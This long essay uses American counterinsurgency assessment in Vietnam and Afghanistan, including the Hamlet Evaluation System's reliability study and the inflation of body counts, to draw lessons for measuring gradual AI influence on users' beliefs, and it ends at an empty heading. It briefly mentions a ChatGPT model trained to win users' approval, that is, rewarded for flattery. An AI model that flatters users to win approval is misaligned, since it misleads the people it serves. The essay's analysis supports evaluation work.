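# Lessons from counterinsurgency assessment for measuring AI's gradual influence on populations

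## What the wars tried to measure, and what diffuse AI influence is

Counterinsurgency is a government's military and political effort to defeat an armed movement that depends on the population's support or compliance. Assessment is the regular judgement of whether such a campaign is getting closer to its goal, and the data staffs gather to make that judgement. In South Vietnam in the 1960s and early 1970s, and again in Afghanistan after 2001, the United States and its allies tried to assess whether people were coming to support a government. Much of that work went wrong, in ways that participants and historians have since described in detail. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar task. More than a billion people use AI, mostly through a handful of systems, and nobody yet knows whether that use is slowly changing what they believe or how their institutions work.

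### Why the population became the objective

David Galula, a French officer who had served in the Algerian War, reduced counterinsurgency to five rules. The first, as listed in Government Executive's *Five Rules of Counterinsurgency* (2007), is that the objective is the population. Galula thought support came from a minority that someone had to organise and that would show itself only once the government looked like the eventual winner, so he did not rely on goodwill to win it. The British general Gerald Templer associated the gentler phrase "hearts and minds" with the campaign in Malaya (1948–60). *‘Hearts and Minds’?* (2009), an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, argues that the phrase misdescribes a highly coercive campaign.

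In Vietnam, this work was usually called pacification, which meant bringing rural areas under government control and winning their support. A government can gain control without support, since a frightened village may obey a government it dislikes. Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and former Marine intelligence officer, found that documents about the Hamlet Evaluation System, the main scheme for rating villages, confused the two. In a chapter of Williams, Bexfield and colleagues' *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, a NATO volume, he notes that some describe the system as a measure of control and others as a measure of active support. Four decades later, the population was again the objective in Afghanistan. White (2017), in *Learning from the Struggle to Assess Counterinsurgency and Stabilization Operations in Afghanistan*, quotes the 2009 review in which General Stanley McChrystal rejected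 a focus on terrain or insurgent forces and wrote that "our objective must be the population".

Progress was easy to measure in earlier wars. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its progress in Vietnam, begins with Normandy in 1944, where commanders could count troops ashore, phase lines passed and, when the advance slowed, hedgerows taken. Vietnam had no front line whose movement could show progress. In Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, eighteen American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions campaigned against a Vietcong division in Tay Ninh province, near Cambodia. American aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance, and American units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties. The Vietcong withdrew towards their Cambodian bases and returned once the American combat units had left. They kept their political hold on the villages, and neither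 the ground the Americans had crossed nor the casualties they reported measured that hold.

### The terms of assessment

A measure of performance records what someone did. The U.S. Army's *Insurgencies and Countering Insurgencies* (2014), a field manual shared with the Marine Corps, gives the number of schools built as an example. For an AI company, it could be the number of safety tests run before a release. A measure of effectiveness records whether the action had its intended effect. For the schools, the manual suggests the number of pupils. For AI, it might be whether people who used a model for six months hold fewer false beliefs than they otherwise would have. The manual warns that building schools and filling them may have no effect on an insurgency, so the value of a measure of effectiveness depends on the theory that links it to the goal.

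Efforts are easier to count than results, but counting them can distort the work. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history of the Vietnam War, describes how American advisers began in 1964 to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from waters where they were more likely to find insurgents. Improving a measured number without improving what it stands for is called gaming.

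A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Commanders have often used the number of attacks as a proxy for security. But according to the Army manual, a low number can mean insurgents control an area uncontested, and White adds that incidents may fall because patrols have shifted to places without militants. An evaluator of AI might count conversations about politics as a proxy for political influence. That count would miss a user who never mentions politics but picks up a view of immigration from advice about where to live.

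Validity is how closely a rating tracks what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is how consistently different observers, or the same observer on two occasions, give the same rating. South Vietnamese commanders padded their rosters with men who were not serving and pocketed the pay. William Westmoreland, the American commander, guessed that such men made up 10 percent of the nominal force, while John Paul Vann, a prominent American adviser, guessed 20 percent, according to *The War in Numbers*. These two well-placed observers differed by a factor of two, which is poor reliability. Another estimate was perfectly repeatable but had almost no validity. American intelligence put the insurgents' political personnel at 39,175 in January 1966 and kept that figure until October 1967, although by May 1967 its own analysts wanted to roughly double it.

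Measurements of chatbots can also lack reliability or validity. Ratings of slant are unreliable if two graders seldom agree on whether an answer is slanted. A political questionnaire that gives a chatbot the same score every time is reliable, but the score has little validity as a measure of influence if the chatbot writes quite differently when a user asks for help with an essay.

An assessor judges change against a baseline, which is the state of affairs before the influence began. The first report of the Hamlet Evaluation System described conditions on 31 January 1967, well over a year after American combat troops had arrived, so it came too late to provide one. A survey of public attitudes that starts in late 2026 has the same defect, because ChatGPT has been public since November 2022.

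### How small effects could add up

Diffuse AI influence means many small effects of everyday AI use that add up to a change in a population or institution, with no single harmful event. A slight slant in millions of AI answers about diet, schools or employers, unlike a forged video of a candidate, leaves no incident to investigate. Because the term covers institutions as well as beliefs, it includes part of what writers on AI risk call gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step loss of human influence over how society runs. Exposure is how much, and in what way, a person or institution is in contact with AI output, directly or through others. Spillover occurs when an exposed person passes the effect on to someone who was not exposed.

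Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, offer the most explicit account of a mechanism. Psychologists already speak of cognitive offloading when people let a tool do mental work, as when a computer stores their passwords. In belief offloading, people hand over the forming, keeping or revising of a belief. Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions:

- **Uptake.** The person adopts the belief at least partly because of how the AI framed or recommended it.
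- **Formation.** The person then reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Integration.** The belief persists and goes on guiding the person in other settings.

In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot which grocery store to use, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and in time comes to feel part of a "posh" set, though their own beliefs might have led them to the cheaper Aldi. If the chatbot had laid out distance, price and quality and left the choice open, the newcomer would have offloaded only the search. The example is deliberately trivial, and it shows why this influence is hard to monitor, since no single step looks like persuasion. The formal definition of belief offloading requires all three conditions, but a later passage allows that the first two may be enough. A survey using the looser reading would find more belief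 offloading than one that also required beliefs to persist.

Such effects can grow through repeated use. The paper borrows a model in which beliefs form a network with perceived norms and evidence, so that a change in a central belief influences the beliefs connected to it. Someone who accepts a chatbot's view of which news sources are reliable will form many later beliefs from those sources without asking the chatbot again. Guingrich and colleagues also cite research on social contagion and tipping points to argue that a belief could spread from person to person even if most users never offload beliefs.

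Their remaining argument is that most users rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so one update could push a great many people the same way. Suppose AI use shifts person *i* on a 100-point attitude scale by *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *b* is a lean common to all users of a model and *e*ᵢ is a personal effect that varies independently around zero, with standard deviation *s*. Across *N* people, the average shift is *b* plus a remainder of typical size *s*/√*N*. If *s* is one point and there are a million users, the remainder is only about a thousandth of a point, because the personal effects nearly cancel. A common lean of a tenth of a point would be hard to detect amid the variation between individuals, but it would still move the population's average by a tenth of a point.

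The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, so it doesn't establish whether *b* differs from zero on any question that matters. It leaves the size and direction of the effects as empirical questions. It also gives a reason to expect a different pattern. A personalised chatbot, one with memory, tends to fit its answers to what a user has said before, and people favour information that confirms what they already think, so heavy use may entrench existing views and drive groups apart. Shared models would have the opposite effect, making people more alike, and both effects could occur at once on different subjects. Aggregation, the combining of many separate measurements into one figure, would be a poor way to detect groups moving apart, because movements in opposite directions can leave the average unchanged.

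### Where the two tasks match

Counterinsurgency is only an analogy for AI influence. A failed measurement in Vietnam can suggest where measurements of AI influence are liable to fail, but it is not evidence that AI changes anyone's beliefs. Each suggestion needs to be checked against the AI case.

Counterinsurgency assessment and the measurement of AI influence both concern attitudes that nobody can observe. An essay at History News Network describes American officers in Vietnam who knew that will, morale and political strength mattered and were hard to measure, and who reported what they could count when superiors pressed them for progress. *Start with the End* (Jasper, Puttonen and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Dutch army, treats this difficulty as common to influence operations in general. Assessors cannot directly measure effects in people's minds, so they have to infer them from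 behaviour. An army can tolerate this limit, and the study goes further, holding that a change of belief has little impact unless favourable behaviour follows. Evaluators of AI have less reason to accept behaviour as a proxy for belief, because a public that had come to argue every question in the same few ways might vote and shop as before for years. Evaluators also cannot rely on asking people, because, as Guingrich and colleagues observe, a person may depend on a chatbot's framing and still experience the belief as their own.

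Counterinsurgency and AI influence both change populations slowly, but the people who want results want them soon. Williams and colleagues note that a counterinsurgency can take decades, while political and budget cycles last four or five years, and they describe subtle pressure to show success in the meantime. They also report that some commands stopped collecting data they later needed. AI studies have a further problem, because developers replace their models so often that a five-year study would outlast the system it was meant to examine.

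Measuring earlier would not fully solve the problem of the missing baseline. Williams and colleagues point out that an assessor has to know what is normal in a place, and that what is normal can change during a mission. Opinion also changes with elections, prices and other media, so even a perfect survey from 2022 would not show what people would have believed in 2026 without chatbots.

Finally, the measurer often has a stake in the result. In Vietnam, American and Vietnamese officers could influence the hamlet ratings for areas where good news helped their careers. *The War in Numbers* recounts that in October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics the Pentagon favoured to show that the war was going badly, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, asked that this not happen again. Such pressures produce optimism bias, in which reports are systematically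 more favourable than the evidence supports. As a remedy, Connable proposes contextual assessment, which would build judgements from local written accounts, keeping their context, instead of from centrally defined numbers. An AI company that studies its own product's effect on users has a similar stake in the result, though that alone does not show that its findings are wrong.

### Where they differ

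A counterinsurgent has a declared goal, which is for the population to support a particular government. The goal may be hazy, and White judges that the American-led force in Afghanistan never achieved clarity of purpose, but it still defines which direction counts as progress. AI companies have no single declared goal for what a population should believe, so their evaluators have to look for shifts in any direction, and someone has to decide separately which shifts are harmful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Counterinsurgency* (2018), the doctrine for all the American services, gives the host government the lead in choosing measures of effectiveness. Chatbot users in many countries have no common body that could take that role.

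Exposure also differs. Galula's fourth rule was that the counterinsurgent never has enough troops for the whole country and must work area by area. An assessor could therefore at least try to compare the areas a programme had reached with those it had not. Exposure to AI is nearly universal in many countries once it includes contact through colleagues, teachers and the text that people read. A person who has never opened a chatbot may work for a manager who uses one every day, so non-users cannot serve as an unexposed group to compare with users.

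The evidence on AI influence, by contrast, is far richer, because AI companies can hold records of the actual words that reached each user, which no pacification officer ever had. But these records are private, so outsiders depend on what a company chooses to release. Connable notes that nearly all the Vietnam reports are now declassified and easy to find online, which is why historians can trace their faults in detail.

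Researchers who measure AI's influence also don't have to collect data in a war zone. Connable writes that many American soldiers and Marines died on missions to count enemy bodies, and that many of the hamlets advisers had to rate were under enemy control or influence. Williams and colleagues add that people may answer differently when the questioner belongs to an army. A researcher who studies chatbot users can telephone them and contact the same people again a year later. Studies of AI therefore need not have the gaps that danger caused in the wartime record, but career interests and pressure for good news could still distort their results.

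## Ratings by officials in the field: the Hamlet Evaluation System

From January 1967, American officers in the South Vietnamese countryside graded every hamlet (a settlement within a village) in their districts once a month, and a computer in Saigon compiled the grades. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes the Hamlet Evaluation System as already highly controversial at the time. It has since had admirers, including Bithorn (2014), whose *The Haunting Rhymes of America’s Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan* criticizes commanders in Afghanistan for paying too much attention to enemy activity and urges them to adopt a similar system.

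The Hamlet Evaluation System covered schools and clinics as well as attacks, unlike the body count, which tallied only enemy dead. The army commissioned an outside test of the system's reliability within its first year. That test is unusually good evidence of what happens when officials rate something they can only partly see.

### How a hamlet got its grade

The ratings came from district advisers. A district adviser was an American officer who led a small team and worked alongside the Vietnamese district chief. About 220 districts had one. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, describe a monthly routine with four steps:

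1. During the month, the adviser visited hamlets, talked to officials and read reports.
2. The adviser then filled in a worksheet for each hamlet, grading 18 indicators from A (best) to E (worst). The indicators covered insurgent military and political activity, the hamlet's defences, government administration, health, education and welfare, and economic development. The worksheet also asked about problems such as refugees and corrupt officials, and about the adviser's confidence in the answers. A hamlet under insurgent control received only the mark "VC".
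3. American staff at province headquarters reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon.
4. Staff in Saigon compiled the results by computer for analysts and managers.

A written description defined each grade. For education, a C meant that children had access to a government primary school but at least a quarter had not enrolled. A B required at least 90 percent to have enrolled, so a hamlet with 80 percent enrolment fitted neither grade. Advisers complained of such gaps, and 28 of the 40 whom Pool and colleagues interviewed had difficulty translating what they saw into the system's terms. Some advisers gave a hamlet an E for medical care because no army medical team visited it, although a good government clinic was five kilometres away. The full guidelines allowed a higher grade in that case, but the worksheet mentioned only the visits.

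Advisers also pointed out that they had nowhere to record whether residents were loyal to the government. Under the guidelines, they were to give an A where the government had done nothing because nothing was needed. An adviser could therefore give a hamlet top marks throughout without recording whether its residents supported the government. This helps to explain why control was confused with support in documents about the system.

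Much of the information was second-hand. Of the 40 advisers, 36 cited their own knowledge of the district, but 30 also relied on the district chief and 18 on village and hamlet chiefs. In 70 percent of the districts, advisers said the only sources available besides themselves were Vietnamese. Fewer than half of the advisers had any language training, and a third visited less than 60 percent of their hamlets in a month. They spent an average of 12.3 hours a month consolidating the information and filling in the worksheets, but one adviser spent 45 minutes and another 40 hours.

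### The 1968 reliability study

The American command wanted an organisation with no stake in the system to test it. The Army Concept Team in Vietnam, an evaluation unit, hired the Simulmatics Corporation, and the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led the project. Fieldwork began in August 1967. Teams of one Special Forces officer and one civilian analyst questioned advisers in 40 districts, promising them anonymity. In 28 of those districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. They asked, for example, whether it was safe to go to the market in the evening, and whether people would move away if they could.

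The students did not visit hamlets graded E or marked "VC" because it was too dangerous. Of the 106 hamlets, advisers had given one an A, 45 a B, 42 a C and 18 a D.

Pool's analysts read each villager's interview and graded the answers by the system's own criteria, which they could do for 16 of its 35 topics. They then averaged the grades for each hamlet. They did the same with the interviews of hamlet chiefs, which covered 23 topics. For a third rating, they used their judgement to choose a grade within the range that the villagers' and chiefs' answers allowed. They then correlated each set of ratings with the advisers' ratings. A correlation of 1 means that one rating predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it does not help predict the other at all.

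| Compared with the advisers' ratings | All factors | Security factors | Development factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | too little information | too little information |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The correlation with villagers is only 0.07, which means the two ratings share about half of one percent of their variation (0.07 squared). With 106 hamlets, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size even if the true figure were zero. On security, by contrast, advisers agreed moderately well with both chiefs and analysts.

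Pool and colleagues also counted how often two ratings fell within one letter grade of each other. Advisers' and villagers' ratings were this close in 68.9 percent of hamlets. Two raters who both favour the middle grades will often agree by chance, so the team calculated how much agreement would occur if a hamlet's actual condition influenced neither rating. They did this by multiplying together the frequencies with which each kind of rater gave each score. The result was 66.8 percent, which is 2.1 percentage points below the actual agreement, or about two hamlets out of 106. Where the ratings differed by more than a grade, the adviser nearly always gave the more favourable one (29.2 percent of hamlets, against 1.9 percent where the villagers did).

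Advisers and villagers agreed more closely on things an observer could count. Their ratings correlated at 0.38 on insurgent military incidents and 0.27 on education, where anyone can count classrooms and pupils. The correlation was 0.05 on the government's response to popular aspirations, zero on the quality of government management, and −0.03 on government information work. These last three indicators come closest to measuring whether people had reason to support the government.

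### The case for "basically sound"

Despite these numbers, Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for reporting on the whole country and on areas as small as a district. They did not trust individual indicators in individual hamlets, and they called only the security ratings reasonably reliable. They based their favourable verdict partly on the number of hamlets where the ratings fell within one grade of each other. That argument is very weak for the villagers' ratings, because chance alone accounts for nearly all of the agreement, but they also had better reasons for the verdict.

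The team said it was testing reliability. No one had an absolute standard of pacification to check the advisers against, and without one, the team wrote, "validity is impossible to prove". When an adviser and a villager disagreed, either could be right. The villager might not know about insurgent units an hour away, or might not want to tell a student from Saigon what people in the hamlet thought. To find out who was right, the team recommended five or six detailed case studies of hamlets and the advisers who rated them.

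They also argued that every comparison rating was itself noisy, so the correlations understated how well advisers tracked actual conditions. Suppose that two ratings have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, meaning the share of each rating's variation that is not random error. If their errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

If both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation of 0.35 between advisers and chiefs corresponds to a respectable true correlation of 0.7. The same correction raises the villagers' 0.07 only to 0.14. For the villagers' true correlation to be 0.7 as well, the two reliabilities would have to average about 0.1. Ratings that noisy could not support any verdict on the advisers, favourable or unfavourable.

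The choice of hamlets may also have lowered the correlations. Ratings correlate less when a sample covers only part of the scale, and this sample had no hamlets from the bottom. An adviser could surely tell a district town from an insurgent base, so including both would have raised the correlations. But the missing hamlets were the ones advisers found hardest to visit, so the study could not test the ratings where they were most likely to be based on hearsay.

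The noise argument depends on the raters having made their mistakes independently, but nearly half of the advisers used village and hamlet chiefs as sources. If a chief told an adviser in July that the hamlet's welfare programme was going well, and told a student the same thing in September, the two ratings would agree even if the chief was wrong. Villagers had less contact with advisers, and their ratings agreed least with the advisers' ratings. The higher correlation with chiefs may therefore reflect shared information as well as accuracy.

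Finally, the study defended the ratings against the charge that career pressure distorted them. Only one of the 40 advisers said he considered how his superior would receive his ratings. Two reported unsuccessful pressure from their Vietnamese counterparts. Province staff denied judging advisers by whether hamlet grades rose. Pool and colleagues also followed rating changes through advisers' tours and saw no sign of steady inflation, although they could not rule out that advisers were failing to report declines. In their monthly averages for 16 provinces, increases outnumber decreases by about five to one, a pattern equally consistent with real improvement and with optimistic rating.

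This evidence comes from the system's first year, when few superiors gave it much attention. Pool and colleagues warned that province staff might start judging advisers by their hamlets' grades as the scores became more prominent. Connable later found that career interests could influence the ratings, but advisers may still have rated honestly at first.

### Which advisers gave higher grades

In seven of the 28 districts with village interviews, the adviser's average rating was more than one letter grade above the analysts'. In one district it was more than a grade below. Pool and colleagues compared the seven optimistic districts with the others in a series of small tables, four of which give these results:

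| Adviser or district | Optimistic districts |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 40 hamlets to rate | 0 of 10 |
| 40 to 79 hamlets | 4 of 13 |
| 80 or more hamlets | 3 of 5 |
| Adviser 1–3 months in the district | 1 of 11 |
| 4–7 months | 2 of 4 |
| More than 7 months | 4 of 13 |
| Adviser with language training | 1 of 16 |
| Without language training | 6 of 12 |
| Civilian adviser present | 0 of 9 |
| No civilian adviser | 7 of 19 |

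The workload result makes sense, but three optimists among five advisers is very little evidence. An adviser with 80 hamlets could not visit them all, and advisers who visited fewer hamlets agreed with the analysts somewhat less often. A busy rater might repeat last month's grade or accept the district chief's account. Even if workload had no effect, all seven optimists would fall outside the ten least busy districts about 3 percent of the time by chance. Pool and colleagues divided the same 28 districts in eleven such ways, so one result that striking would not be surprising.

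The optimistic advisers may have been right. Advisers who drew on the widest range of sources were optimistic in three of seven districts, compared with one of six for those who drew on the narrowest. Pool and colleagues took this as a hint that the optimists might know more than the analysts did. But advisers with language training and those who visited hamlets were less optimistic, which suggests the opposite, since being able to speak to villagers and going to see them should have made advisers better informed. The study had too few districts to show which explanation was correct.

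### Whether a steady lean leaves trends intact

Pool and colleagues accepted that advisers were more favourable than the other sources overall. They argued that this cast no doubt on the trends, because a difference in the baseline does not affect a trend. In symbols, let *T* be a hamlet's true condition on a five-point scale, where A is 5 and E is 1, and let *b* be the adviser's lean. The reported score is *T* + *b*, and the change between two dates is

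reported change = change in *T* + change in *b*.

If ratings are always half a grade too high, a hamlet that improves from 3.0 to 3.3 will appear to improve from 3.5 to 3.8. The ratings still show the correct gain of 0.3, even though both levels are wrong. This is a good argument, and people who work with imperfect measures often rely on it.

It fails if the lean changes. If true conditions stay at 3.0 for a year while the lean grows from 0.2 to 0.6 of a grade, the reported grade will rise from 3.2 to 3.6 even though nothing has improved. If conditions had worsened by 0.4 over the same year, the reported grade would have stayed at 3.2.

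Some of the study's results suggest that the lean could change. Only one of the 11 newest advisers was optimistic, compared with six of the 17 who had been in place longer. This does not prove that optimism grew during a tour, because the numbers are tiny and the study compared different advisers at one moment rather than following the same advisers over time. It does mean that a constant lean was not a safe assumption.

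Staff changes could have the same effect without any individual adviser becoming more optimistic. The figures for language training, taken at face value, illustrate this. Sixteen of the 28 advisers had such training, and a quarter of all the districts were optimistic. If the army had later cut back its language courses so that trained officers filled only 30 percent of the posts, the expected share of optimistic districts would have risen to 37 percent, and the national average would have risen with it.

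Revisions to the form also affected the ratings. The command revised the system in May 1967, and the following month, between 68 and 91 percent of the sampled districts, depending on the region, changed at least some ratings. The range had been 30 to 70 percent in earlier months, and it generally fell to between 17 and 55 percent afterwards. New advisers also disrupted the series, since half of them changed their predecessor's ratings in their first month. Pool and colleagues proposed that advisers use an asterisk to mark any rating they changed because they understood the hamlet better, not because anything had happened there. Analysts could then have left those changes out of the trend.

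Defending the trends required a second round of interviews. The study compared advisers with villagers only once, so it could estimate the gap in late 1967 but not show whether it was stable. Repeating the interviews in the same hamlets a year later would have tested the assumption of stability directly.

### The 1970 redesign

According to Hunt in *New Directions*, the Nixon White House believed that the Hamlet Evaluation System produced vague, ambiguous findings, and knew that claims based on its scores met with scepticism. In January 1970 the command replaced the system with a new version. A command manual from September 1971, included in the documentation for the National Archives' *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) Basic Master File, 1969*, describes the old ratings as subjective and multidimensional, meaning that one grade could depend on several things.

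Under the new version, advisers answered multiple-choice questions instead of giving letter grades, and a computer in Saigon calculated the grades. There were 139 questions at first and 165 from January 1971. By 1971 an adviser answered 21 questions about each hamlet and four about each village every month, plus another 59 per hamlet and 81 per village every quarter. Province staff could add comments but could not alter an adviser's answers.

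The scoring used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For each possible answer, the computer held an estimate of how likely that answer was in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on. In simplified form,

probability of a grade, given the answers ∝ prior probability of the grade × probability of each answer in a hamlet of that grade.

Suppose, in an invented example with only two grades, that A and E are equally likely before an adviser reports on a hamlet. The adviser reports that no armed insurgents entered the hamlet this month, which is 90 percent likely in an A hamlet and 30 percent likely in an E hamlet. The odds of an A become three to one. The adviser also reports that the hamlet's officials sleep there at night, which is 80 percent likely in an A hamlet and 20 percent likely in an E hamlet. The odds rise to twelve to one, a probability of about 92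 percent. The real system spread the probability over five grades and converted the result to a number between 1 and 5. It gave no grade when the answers left the five probabilities too close to equal.

This was more reliable, at least in design, because two advisers are more likely to agree on whether officials sleep in a hamlet than on whether its administration deserves a B. Analysts could also go back to the answers and score them differently. The National Archives' *Hamlet Evaluation System Files (HAMLA), 1967-1969* (2023), a guide to the surviving data, describes a group that used ten of the answers to place each hamlet in one of ten security categories.

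But some of the new questions still required judgement. The manuals list topics such as the effectiveness of local militias, the legitimacy of the insurgents' political organisation and residents' support for the enemy. Advisers may also have been able to tell which answers would raise a grade, even though scoring was central. The manual's account of the redesign describes central scoring but does not mention secrecy. Even if nobody told advisers the probabilities, they could guess that insurgent taxation would count against a hamlet.

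Central scoring also moved some of the judgement from the field to Saigon. The probabilities were estimates, and an error in one would affect the score of every hamlet in the country. Under the old system, one adviser's misreading of the guidelines affected only one district, and separate misreadings could partly cancel in the national average.

The redesign did not reduce the workload either. An adviser with 80 hamlets had 1,680 hamlet questions to answer each month and 4,720 more each quarter. To save effort, Saigon printed the previous quarter's answers on the new form, and the adviser crossed out any that had changed. An unchanged answer could mean that the adviser had checked it or that nobody had. The resulting series would be very consistent from quarter to quarter, and a slowly deteriorating hamlet could keep its old answers for months.

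The change of method created a break in the record, but the two systems overlapped for six months. The National Archives hold ratings from the old system up to December 1969 and trial data from the new one starting in July 1969. An analyst can compare the two methods on the same hamlets over those months and estimate how much of any jump in January 1970 came from the change of method.

The best later evidence that the ratings had some validity comes from *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, which used the system's data and found that killings of civilians depended on how much control each side had in a place, as existing theories of civil war predicted. Purely random ratings would not have produced this pattern. The finding supports the ratings as a measure of control, the aspect on which advisers had agreed most with other observers in 1967. It offers no comparable support for using them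 to measure villagers' opinions of the government.

### AI models that grade conversations

An AI company can have a model read millions of conversations and label each one for signs that the chatbot influenced the user, as Anthropic has done with Claude conversations. The usual check is to have people label a sample of the same conversations and see how often the model agrees with them. Pool and colleagues ran this kind of test, and the check has the same limits as theirs.

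Raw agreement can be high by chance. Suppose the model and a human labeller each flag 5 percent of conversations as showing influence, picking them at random. They will agree in 90.5 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), nearly always because neither flagged the conversation. An agreement rate of 92 percent would then be about as uninformative as the 68.9 percent in Vietnam. A company that publishes an agreement rate should also publish the rate expected by chance.

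Agreement well above chance would show that the model reads transcripts much as people do. That would be evidence that the ratings are reliable, but not that they are right about users, because the model and the human labeller see only the same transcript. A user who types "good point, you've convinced me" may be ending the conversation politely, while another may close the window without replying and vote differently in November. The model and the labeller would probably agree with each other and be wrong about both users. Villagers in Vietnam had their own knowledge of the hamlet, but a labeller has no separate knowledge of the user and is more like an adviser whose only source is the hamlet chief.

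Changes in rater bias are also a problem when measuring AI's influence. If a company replaces its grading model or rewrites the instructions, the share of flagged conversations may rise even though users have not changed. Nobody could return to a hamlet as it was in 1967, but a company can keep a fixed set of conversations, where its privacy rules allow, and grade them again whenever it changes the grading model or instructions. Any difference in the results must come from the grader. This check would miss a change in how people write, for instance if users stopped thanking chatbots and the grader had been treating thanks as a sign of agreement.

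A company cannot grade some conversations, such as those with open-weight models that people run on their own computers. As with the E hamlets, nobody should assume that these conversations resemble the ones it can grade.

To test validity, an evaluator needs information from outside the transcript. They could recruit consenting users, ask their views on a set of subjects before they use the chatbot, and ask again a month afterwards. If the users whose conversations the model flagged had changed their minds no more than the others, the label would not be a valid measure of lasting influence, even if every human labeller agreed with it.

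## Counts that carry rewards: enemy dead and user approval

In 1967 a district adviser had little to gain from giving a hamlet a higher grade, but an infantry commander's promotion could depend on his unit's body count, the number of enemy dead it reported. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT model that it had trained partly to win users' approval, as measured by clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. With both body counts and user approval, the people in charge rewarded a count that they also used to judge how well things were going.

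### The crossover point

American commanders never had permission to invade North Vietnam or Laos on a large scale, so they placed much of their hope in attrition, which meant wearing down communist forces in South Vietnam. The calculation behind it was simple:

change in enemy strength = replacements − losses.

The "crossover point" was the point at which the communists would start losing soldiers faster than they replaced them, whether by recruiting in the South or sending troops from the North. Their forces would then shrink, perhaps until their leaders gave up. According to *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of how the American military has assessed its operations, the body count was the main measure of progress towards that point from 1966 to 1968.

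The command in Saigon estimated enemy losses by adding to the reported body count an allowance for wounded men who would die later or never fight again. *The War in Numbers* puts this allowance at 28 for every 100 known dead, rising to 35 by 1967. At the 1967 rate, a report of 1,000 bodies became an estimated loss of 1,350 men, and every 100 invented bodies added 135 to the estimate.

Westmoreland believed in March 1967 that his forces had reached the crossover point, but American soldiers were still dying in combat in 1972. According to the official Joint Chiefs of Staff history of the war, he told President Lyndon Johnson in April 1967 that the war might end in two years with about 200,000 more troops, or might last at least another three with about 80,000.

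### How units counted

After a fight, soldiers were supposed to count the bodies and report the number to headquarters. They often could not, because the enemy had carried off its dead or the ground was too dangerous to search. Units also followed different rules about whom to count, and Mushen and Schroden note that some included civilians.

Headquarters pressed for high body counts, and officers who did not report them were less likely to be promoted. Some officers counted civilians caught in the crossfire as enemy troops, and others made numbers up. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled that when he told callers on the radio he did not know his body count, they told him to make one up, and he would say 250 to get rid of them.

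Officers could also raise the count without lying. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) describes units going on unnecessary missions to find more of the enemy. Both practices are gaming, but an inspector who checked every body would have caught only Schwarzkopf's false report of 250, because the needless missions produced real bodies and an accurate count.

### How inaccurate the count was

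The national total of enemy dead reported in Vietnam may have been fairly close to the truth, although several generals who had served there later called the body count worthless or a lie. *The War in Numbers* argues that the communist dead whom nobody could count roughly balanced the dead whom officers invented, and may have outnumbered them. Askonas estimates that the total was off by no more than 15 or 20 percent.

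Their explanations are hard to reconcile. Askonas says that artillery and bombing produced the largest share of the count, and that assessments of those attacks were more careful than infantry reports. According to *The War in Numbers*, troops could seldom inspect the places that artillery and aircraft had hit, so many deaths there went uncounted. The figures for checking either account are also rough. The Vietnamese government has put communist losses at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing, numbers so round that they are probably estimates.

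Even if uncounted deaths from bombing offset the invented ones and left the total nearly right, that did not make the individual reports useful. A commander comparing two battalions still needed to know which one had reported invented deaths.

An error of 15 percent was also large enough to matter for the crossover point, which depended on a small difference between two large numbers. If the enemy really lost 7,000 soldiers a month and replaced them with 7,500, its strength would grow by 500 a month. If the Americans overstated losses by 15 percent, they would count 8,050 and conclude that the enemy was shrinking by 550 a month. Askonas is still right that a modest error need not ruin a general picture of the war.

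American officials knew that enemy losses were overstated. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, contains the argument that this bias was "reasonably consistent", so the trend was still informative. Pool and colleagues defended the hamlet ratings in the same way, but the argument is weaker for enemy losses, because the crossover point depends on whether losses exceed replacements, not on the trend in losses. Even a steady overstatement makes the Americans believe they have reached that point too early.

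### The estimate that should have caught the error

An independent estimate of enemy strength could have exposed a false claim of crossover, because an army that loses more soldiers than it replaces should shrink. But the command also wanted this estimate to be low. When its analysts proposed raising it in May 1967, Westmoreland blocked the higher figures because he was worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react.

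That summer the Central Intelligence Agency pushed for a total well above 400,000, when the published figure was 297,000. The command solved its problem by dropping the militia and political personnel from its total between September and October 1967. Although it raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops, the total fell from 295,840 to 235,852. Anyone who compared only the two totals would have thought the enemy had lost a fifth of its strength in a month.

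The pressure also affected counts in the remaining categories. In August the new intelligence chief, Phillip Davidson, had told his officers that the figure for combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend". At the end of January 1968, as the communists launched the Tet Offensive, a surprise attack across South Vietnam, the command put North Vietnamese units in the South at 55,744 men. By July its officers accepted that the true figure for January had been 93,501. Fear of an embarrassing number had an effect similar to that of a reward for undercounting, although no one had offered the analysts promotions for leaving out enemy soldiers.

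### What an accurate count would have missed

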